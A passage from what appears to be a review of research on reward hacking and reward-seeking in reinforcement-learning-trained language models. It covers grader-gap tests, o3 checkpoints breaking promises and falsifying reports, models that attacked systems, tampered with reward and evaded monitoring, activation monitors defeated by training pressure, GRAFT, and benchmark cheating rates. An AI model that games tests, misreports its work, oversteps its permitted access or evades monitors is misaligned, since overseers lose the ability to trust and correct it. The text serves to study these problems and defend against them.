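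*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post on toy scaling laws, addresses that question with a mathematical model. In the model, the policy attempts a task either by reasoning about how to get reward or by using methods specific to the task. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves faster the more the policy uses that approach, and either can eventually earn perfect reward. In a single environment, the policy comes to favor reasoning about reward if that approach starts out more successful and the task-specific one is slow to catch up, or if reasoning about reward improves much faster.

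Adding environments changes the outcome because learning in one carries over to others. The effect is easiest to see in a simplified version where only the habit of reasoning about reward carries over. Let p be the share of attempts that use such reasoning and g its current advantage in average reward. A gradient step on a policy with one adjustable parameter raises the log-odds of p in proportion to p(1 − p)g. If each of N environments passes a fraction c of its push to every other one, the push is 1 + (N − 1)c times as large. Meanwhile the task-specific methods improve, and g shrinks towards zero. Let A be the sum of g over training, in units set by the learning rate. From a small starting share p₀, reasoning about reward becomes dominant roughly when

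p₀ · A · (1 + (N − 1)c) > 1

With A = 10 and c = 0.1, a starting share of 1% requires about 100 environments, and a share of 0.1% requires about 1,000. The fuller simulations in *Physics of RL* also show that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it requires. In these simulations, the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The simulations assume that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as task-specific skill. They also assume that ordinary improvement at a task does not help the reward-seeking approach, which the post calls unrealistic. One commenter objected that the simulations include no penalty for reasoning about reward, which may be wasted effort if the policy needs the task skill anyway. The commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with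 reward. Varied training might therefore favour general competence rather than reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The team tested it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Finding out whether a particular run produced a reward-seeker still requires testing the model itself.

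### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues create a disagreement between the grader and another authority, then see which one the model follows. Because the model might not accept a claim made in a prompt, they fine-tune it on generated documents, such as news articles, manuals and meeting transcripts, written as though the claim were true.

Teaching one belief is not enough. Suppose the model learns that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, and then starts writing them. It may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. The method therefore teaches two opposed preferences at once:

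1. Choose a feature with two acceptable and mutually exclusive forms, such as comprehensions and for-loops.
2. Write documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another authority prefers loops. Write a second set with the preferences swapped.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The documents describe only what the authorities prefer. They leave out how AI models respond, because a model could imitate those responses. Each authority has roughly 4,600 documents, and the researchers matched the sets for length, variety and tone.

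Write G for the grader, D for the opposing authority, f for the feature and ¬f for its alternative. Then

grader gap = rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers ¬f − rate of f when G prefers ¬f and D prefers f

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its solutions and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. A general tendency to use comprehensions raises both rates, so it largely cancels out of the gap.

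Raw gaps are hard to compare when a rate is near 0% or 100%, so the main results are given as differences in log-odds, log(rate/(1 − rate)). On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to 98% are both increases of about 1.

### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance which authority an ordinary model follows, so Højmark and colleagues first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version favoured the authority it had learned to please. On comprehensions, for example, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

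The result mostly held on three other coding evaluations. In the one exception, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, which had less effect than the other versions' did, and note that the original model already leaned towards the grader. The gap had still moved towards users compared with the original. A change between two related models is therefore easier to trust than the sign of a single gap.

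They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Averaged over the three opposing authorities, the gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the unmodified gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the reward-hacking version, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The choice between loops and comprehensions is unrelated to the hacks the models learned, so training a model to game its target can make it more sensitive to graders in general. The size of the effect seems to vary a lot between models.

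### The trend in o3 and the honesty tests

The main experiment used four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The opposing authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three features of coding style and two directions.

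The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose between the earliest and latest checkpoints, whichever authority was set against the grader. The gap changed comparatively little for pairs that left out the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to anything they read about authorities. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks but smaller on two of the other core evaluations, where the evidence was mixed. The researchers checked several other explanations, including that later checkpoints absorb documents better, and concluded that none accounted for the trend.

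They then replaced coding style with honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set reversed this. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool and then cannot finish its task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Gap |
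|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often before reading any documents, so its dishonesty did not come from them. The documents made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also read in them that the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, where the model is pressured to falsify a report, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late. Both tests resemble situations in the documents, so the model did not have to generalise far.

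The trend comes from a single production run. The one available replication, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find it in Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after training on verifiable rewards. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the effect, or Olmo may have absorbed the documents less well, but these are guesses. Reinforcement learning can be accompanied by growing sensitivity to graders, as it was in o3, but the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that it always is.

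### What the grader gap leaves open

A large gap does not show why a model cares about its grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to avoid modification and gain influence later. Both motives produce the same gap while a grader is present, but the second is more dangerous because it gives the model no reason to keep pleasing graders once they lose power over it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several related motives that would do about equally well in training.

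The meaning of a gap also depends on what the grader conflicts with. A model that sides with the grader against EU law might assume that its developers want whatever their grader rewards. That explanation is less plausible when the model sides with the grader against the developers' stated wishes, so this comparison is the most informative about whether the model follows its developers' intentions.

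Small gaps are ambiguous too. The model may not pursue the grader's approval, or it may have failed to recall the documents during the task. Recall was low in some of the environments that Højmark and colleagues used. The model may also represent whatever scores it as something different from the fictional grader in the documents. Before reporting a small gap as good news, a developer should show that the model absorbed the beliefs in the documents, and that the same procedure finds a large gap in a version trained to pursue the grader's approval.

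Even a convincing result applies only to the kind of task tested. A model might consider graders when writing code but ignore them in conversation. The researchers therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs.

### What gaming a target can teach a model

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that learning to hack can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They gave a pretrained model knowledge of possible exploits, through documents or prompts, and trained it on some of Anthropic's own coding environments. The model learned to hack, as they expected, but it also began to cooperate with malicious users, attempt sabotage and pretend to be aligned, although nothing in its training directly rewarded these behaviours. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misconduct persisted when it worked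 as an agent.

One remedy they tested is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that hacking is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to hack, but it is less likely to associate hacking with malice. Inoculation prompting greatly reduced the other misconduct. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* points out that some misalignment remained and that the model still hacked after training.

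In August 2026, Anthropic researchers described a larger experiment. They trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable, to approximate a training run in which developers had made little effort to prevent hacking. In simulated security tasks, the trained model went outside its permitted limits and attacked other systems to get the answers. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, evade monitoring and give dangerous advice when a grader seemed to favour it. The checkpoint that training started from never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations, which suggests that the additional training was responsible. To find out how much of the effect came from the hackable environments rather than from more reinforcement learning, researchers would need to train a copy on patched versions of the same environments.

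This model's misconduct was tied to the score. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader, and it appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader or where misconduct would not have raised its score. The researchers found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research or reward-seeking beyond the episode (accepting a lower score on the current task to gain more reward later). This is reassuring, but the model still took long sequences of harmful actions within one task.

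The models in the two experiments need different tests. The 2025 model would misbehave even with no score at stake, so tests without a grader could catch it. The 2026 model passed most ordinary alignment evaluations, and exposing it required tasks with a visible score and a harmful way to raise that score. The environments with countable hacks described earlier have both features, though the harm in them is mild.

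### Making score-seeking cheap to satisfy

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current models' score-chasing as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like a real motive. Because flawed training may strengthen some motive of this kind, Redwood's "spillway" proposal is to choose a relatively safe one in advance. Before reinforcement learning, developers would teach the model to want a high score on the current task, as they define it, and nothing further. They could do this with generated documents, example reasoning or a written description of the model's character. When the model hacks the reward during training, the updates should strengthen this motive rather than a more dangerous one. In deployment, developers would tell the model that any benign action will get the maximum score.

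The promise works by giving the model the same score whichever action it takes, so the score no longer affects its choice. Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.9 to its score and 0.1 to helping the user. Hacking a test scores 1 and is worth 0 to the user, while honestly reporting failure scores 0.2 and is worth 0.8. The weighted total is 0.90 for hacking and 0.26 for honesty, so the model hacks. If both actions earn the full score of 1, the total for hacking is still 0.90 but the total for honesty rises to 0.98, so the model reports the failure.

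This depends on the model believing the promise. In the example, it will report honestly only if it thinks the promise is at least 89% likely to be true. Some desire to help must also have survived training, because with a weight of zero on helping, the two actions tie and the model has no reason to prefer honesty. Redwood regards the survival of that desire as a major uncertainty, since a model that wants only a high score can meet every requirement of training. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates a "rich-get-richer" process, in which reinforcement learning further strengthens tendencies that are already strong. That supports the idea of choosing the motive early, but the same process could let a strong score-seeking motive displace the others.

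The hacks must also come from the motive, because a model that skips difficult tests by reflex will keep skipping them however high a score it expects. And the motive must stay the same throughout deployment. It must not drift into a desire for reward in later episodes or for rewards that someone other than the developer offers.

Even if all this holds, the proposal has drawbacks. Talking about scores may make hacking more common during training, and a model with a single goal may plan better than one with a collection of habits. The model might also learn to work hard only for a score, and promising it a full score would then make it less useful. Redwood therefore presents the idea as a fallback for developers who doubt they can produce an aligned model in other ways. It has announced experiments but not yet reported results. Contrastive beliefs would suit such experiments, since a model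 that believes its score is already assured should have a grader gap close to zero.

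## Judging claims that a method resists gaming

"This method resists reward hacking" can be a statement about a single training run, about the method in general or about why the trained model behaves as it does. These statements need different evidence. The table gives the minimum for each:

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| The policy did not game the target in this run | A reference measure recorded throughout training that does not fall while the training score rises, and an upper bound on the hack rate |
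| The method lowers gaming at equal capability | Matched runs without the method in which the model does hack, with several seeds each and honest success compared alongside the hack rate |
| The effect lasts | Runs well past the point where undefended models hack, a stronger model, a second model family, and kinds of hack that the method's designers did not prepare for |
| The trained model does not act on beliefs about reward | A small gap in the contrastive-belief test, with proof that the model absorbed the beliefs and that the test detects a known reward-seeker |

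Models need to be compared at equal capability because a method can reduce hacking merely by slowing learning. Suppose a defended model hacks 5% of tasks and honestly solves 30%, while an undefended one hacks 20% and honestly solves 60%. The undefended run may have passed through a checkpoint that also hacked 5% and solved 30%, in which case stopping there would have worked just as well as the defence.

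The last claim is the hardest to establish, but it does not imply the others, since gaming can be mere habit.

### Confining hacks to parameters that developers delete

If developers penalise every response that a monitor flags, the policy may switch to hacks that the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative called GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged. GRAFT freezes a pretrained model and adds two sets of new neurons, a "retain" set and a "forget" set. Responses that the monitor flags update only the forget set, and all other responses update both. After training, GRAFT deletes the forget set, which ideally removes the hacks too.

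This requires a change to GRPO. Suppose a group of eight contains four flagged hacks and one honest solution, each with a reward of 1, and three failures with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.625, so the honest solution is 0.375 above it and each failure is 0.625 below. The retain set is trained only on these four unflagged responses, so its updates would mostly make responses less likely. GRAFT therefore averages over the unflagged responses alone, which gives an average of 0.25 and makes the four differences sum to zero. GRAFT also trains the retain set by itself on separate coding problems that offer no way to hack, because the model will have to work without the forget set.

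The main experiment first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the contaminated examples from Khalifa and colleagues, then trained it on *Countdown-Code*. The monitor caught every case in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but it missed all other hacks, such as removing the rule that each number be used once.

With a penalty on flagged responses, the model stopped using the hack that the monitor could see and instead removed the rule in about 26% of responses. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the run was clean. With GRAFT, up to 38% of responses contained the visible hack before the deletion. Afterwards only 1.6% contained any hack, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. The final model also solved roughly 16 percentage points more of the puzzles in a version where hacking is impossible.

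The most useful control ignored the monitor, updated both sets on every response and then deleted one. It solved about as many hack-free puzzles as GRAFT but hacked in roughly 22% of responses. This comparison, based on eight seeds for GRAFT and three for the control, supports the claim that GRAFT reduces gaming at equal capability. The runs with no intervention are less useful for comparison because two of the three collapsed.

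It is less clear why GRAFT also prevented the hacks that the monitor missed. These hidden hacks never emerged in this experiment, probably because the visible hack already earned full reward and the policy had little to gain from finding another. If that is the reason, GRAFT might fail when a hidden hack earns more reward than a visible one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in some smaller experiments the hidden hacks did appear during training and the deletion still suppressed them. Ward and colleagues suggest other mechanisms but have only limited evidence for them.

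There is some evidence that the effect extends to new hacks. On a hackable set of LeetCode programming problems, the trained model often wrote the expected answers into its code, a hack it could not have practised in *Countdown-Code*. Its hack rate on the LeetCode problems was 39.6% before the deletion and 9.9% after it, close to the starting model's 11.5%.

Other results are less favourable to GRAFT. When only half of the *Countdown-Code* prompts allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. In six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model, training with GRAFT led to the least hacking, but the model often learned the intended task less well than when it was trained with a penalty. In a variant of one of these tasks, the policy tried to hack on every prompt, so it produced no honest answers for training to reinforce.

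Ward and colleagues also adapted GRAFT to supervised fine-tuning, training a 32-billion-parameter model on coding-agent transcripts, half of which showed hacking. The model never hacked on 99 test tasks, even when the prompt told it to. With one attempt per task, the true rate could still be up to 3%, and the result comes from a single seed.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe their experiments in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* as "limited to small models and simple monitors". To show that the effect lasts, they would need a long reinforcement learning run on tasks with many steps, using a stronger policy and a language model as the monitor. They chose this study's environments knowing that penalties fail there, so they would also need to test the method in environments chosen without that knowledge.

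### Penalties that failed after step 300

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found that penalties can work, depending on how they are used in training. They trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on programming problems whose test software had three known weaknesses. Before this training, they fitted monitors to the model's internal activations as it read synthetic examples of hacking and honest work. Their main monitor uses representational effective theory (RET), which compresses the history of activations into a few numbers and uses one as the hacking score. They compared it with simpler monitors, such as a linear probe, whose score is a weighted sum of the current activations.

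They used the monitors in two ways. The first, reward shaping, lowers the reward for flagged text and removes the bonus for passing the tests if a response is heavily flagged. The second, a direct penalty, adds the monitor's score to the loss, so gradients flow through the monitor into the model. Training can then lower the score by changing the activations that the monitor reads, even if the behaviour stays the same.

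The study compared seven conditions, with three seeds each, over 720 steps. One was a control without a monitor. The table shows how the other six ended, including whether each monitor still flagged a stored set of known hacking responses when the trained model read them:

| Condition | Runs in which hacking stayed low | Known hacks flagged at step 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping, RET | 3 of 3 | Nearly all |
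| Reward shaping, linear probe | 3 of 3 | Nearly all |
| Direct penalty, RET with a linear output | 2 of 3 | None |
| Direct penalty, standard RET | 0 of 3 | None |
| Direct penalty, linear probe | 0 of 3 | None |
| Direct penalty, difference of means | 0 of 3 | None |

Both RET penalties kept hacking low for about the first 300 steps. Anyone who stopped the experiment there would have recommended a method that later failed in four of six runs. The monitors raised no alarms in any of the six runs, whether or not hacking stayed low. The standard RET monitor still almost always scored hacking text higher than other text, but its scores no longer crossed the alarm threshold. Resetting the threshold might help, but Ustaomeroglu and Qu have not tested this.

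Reward shaping succeeded in all six runs, and the trained models gave more honest, passing answers on 1,061 held-out problems than either the control or the untrained model. This is evidence that reward shaping reduced gaming without a loss of capability, and it shows that the effect lasted for twice the original training length. It does not show that RET is needed, because the linear probe did equally well. Three successful runs per monitor are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. A version of reward shaping that used the difference-of-means monitor collapsed by step 90 and is not among the seven conditions.

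Ward and colleagues' penalty also lowered the reward, yet it led to hidden hacks. The results probably differed because Ward and colleagues' monitor had a deliberate blind spot, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu's had learned from examples of all three weaknesses.

The evaluation looked for the same known exploits. It counted an answer as an honest success if the answer passed the first ten tests and showed none of those exploits, so a program that stored the expected outputs could count. This happened in a related experiment, where the researchers used RET to steer an already hacking model away from exploits as it wrote. The exploits disappeared, but some programs still stored the expected outputs, and at least one passed the tests. The most important missing test is therefore one in an environment with a weakness that the monitor has never seen. The study also needs a second model family, and a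 monitor whose alarm threshold the researchers set without looking at a hacking model's responses.

### Documents that excuse hacking

Inoculation prompting can keep a model that learns to hack from misbehaving more widely, but only if the developer controls the training prompts. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether training a model on documents beforehand could give the same protection. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 generated documents that present hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses.

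The model appeared to accept this. It praised hacking when asked directly, defended the view in debate, and approved of hacking responses like those it would later produce. The researchers then trained it with GRPO for 24 steps on 103 coding problems whose tests were incorrect, so it could pass them only by hacking. They measured misalignment in simulated conversations and in two scenarios that tempt the model to blackmail someone or frame a colleague.

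The documents did not reduce misalignment. Hacking models given the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across four runs, while ordinary hacking models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across five. Only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five puts the four highest scores together, which gives a p-value of 0.008. Models given the documents and then trained on a patched version of the environment were less misaligned than those that learned to hack, so neither the documents nor reinforcement learning in general explains the whole result.

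It is less certain whether the documents made the misalignment worse. They raised misalignment in the blackmail scenario before any reinforcement learning, although the groups still differed when that scenario was excluded. They also made the model start hacking sooner, so it had practised hacking more by step 24. Comparing the groups after equal amounts of hacking would help to separate these effects.

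In another experiment, documents that linked hacking with particular ethical views did lead hacking models to express those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between hacking and bad character. The study's negative result comes from one model and one set of documents, in a short training run. The study does not test whether documents prevent gaming, because the environment was built to teach gaming.

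The study is also relevant to claims about a model's motives, because the model's answers about hacking did not predict how further training would change it. Højmark and colleagues also use generated documents, but they measure the model's behavior immediately afterwards. Their test therefore does not depend on the beliefs lasting through more reinforcement learning, although its result may not hold after further training either.

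### The cheating rates of December 2026

In a TechRadar news story, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, and asked in the subtitle whether this was the end of reward hacking. The story's figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

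| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same benchmark. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places.

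An average over 25 scenarios can hide a concentrated weakness. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models. The benchmark also defines cheating broadly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that it includes crossing a boundary as well as tampering with a scorer. In one example, an agent asked to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is misconduct, but it could be carelessness rather than an attempt to earn a higher score.

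Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which stops developers from training on them. A model may still recognise an unfamiliar scenario as a test and behave better because of it. The tracker's overview reports neither a check for this nor how often each model completed the tasks honestly. Without the honest completion rate, readers cannot tell whether a model with a low rate is more honest or finds the tasks easier.

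On these scenarios, the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated much less than most rivals. This result compares finished models and does not establish any of the four claims about training. The companies' models differ in size, data and training, so the benchmark can't show which method lowered the rate of cheating, or whether any of the models gamed its target during training. Testing the same model before and after a single change to its training would begin to show whether that change reduces cheating.

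Rates also depend heavily on the tasks. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Those were earlier models on different tasks, so the two results do not conflict.

### Errors that recur

A short training run can make a method that only delays gaming look as if it prevents it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's direct penalties are the clearest example, and *Rubric Dropout* also mostly slowed a decline.

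A result from one model family may not hold in others. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used only gpt-oss, Jose and Stastny used only Llama, and Ward and colleagues' larger models were all Qwen models. Inoculation prompting prevented wider misalignment in Jose and Stastny's Llama model, but they note that a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in other models.

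In most of these experiments, the researchers tested only for hacks they had defined in advance. Real hacks can be harder to foresee. For example, InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Researchers can test whether a defence works against unanticipated hacks by hiding some kinds of hack from its designers. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does something similar for prompts. It plants detectable hacks in command-line tasks and varies how much the prompt reveals about them, to see whether a warning also prevents exploits it does not cover. For a training method, one team could prepare the monitor or penalty for certain weaknesses while another plants different ones in the training environment and reveals them only after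 the run.
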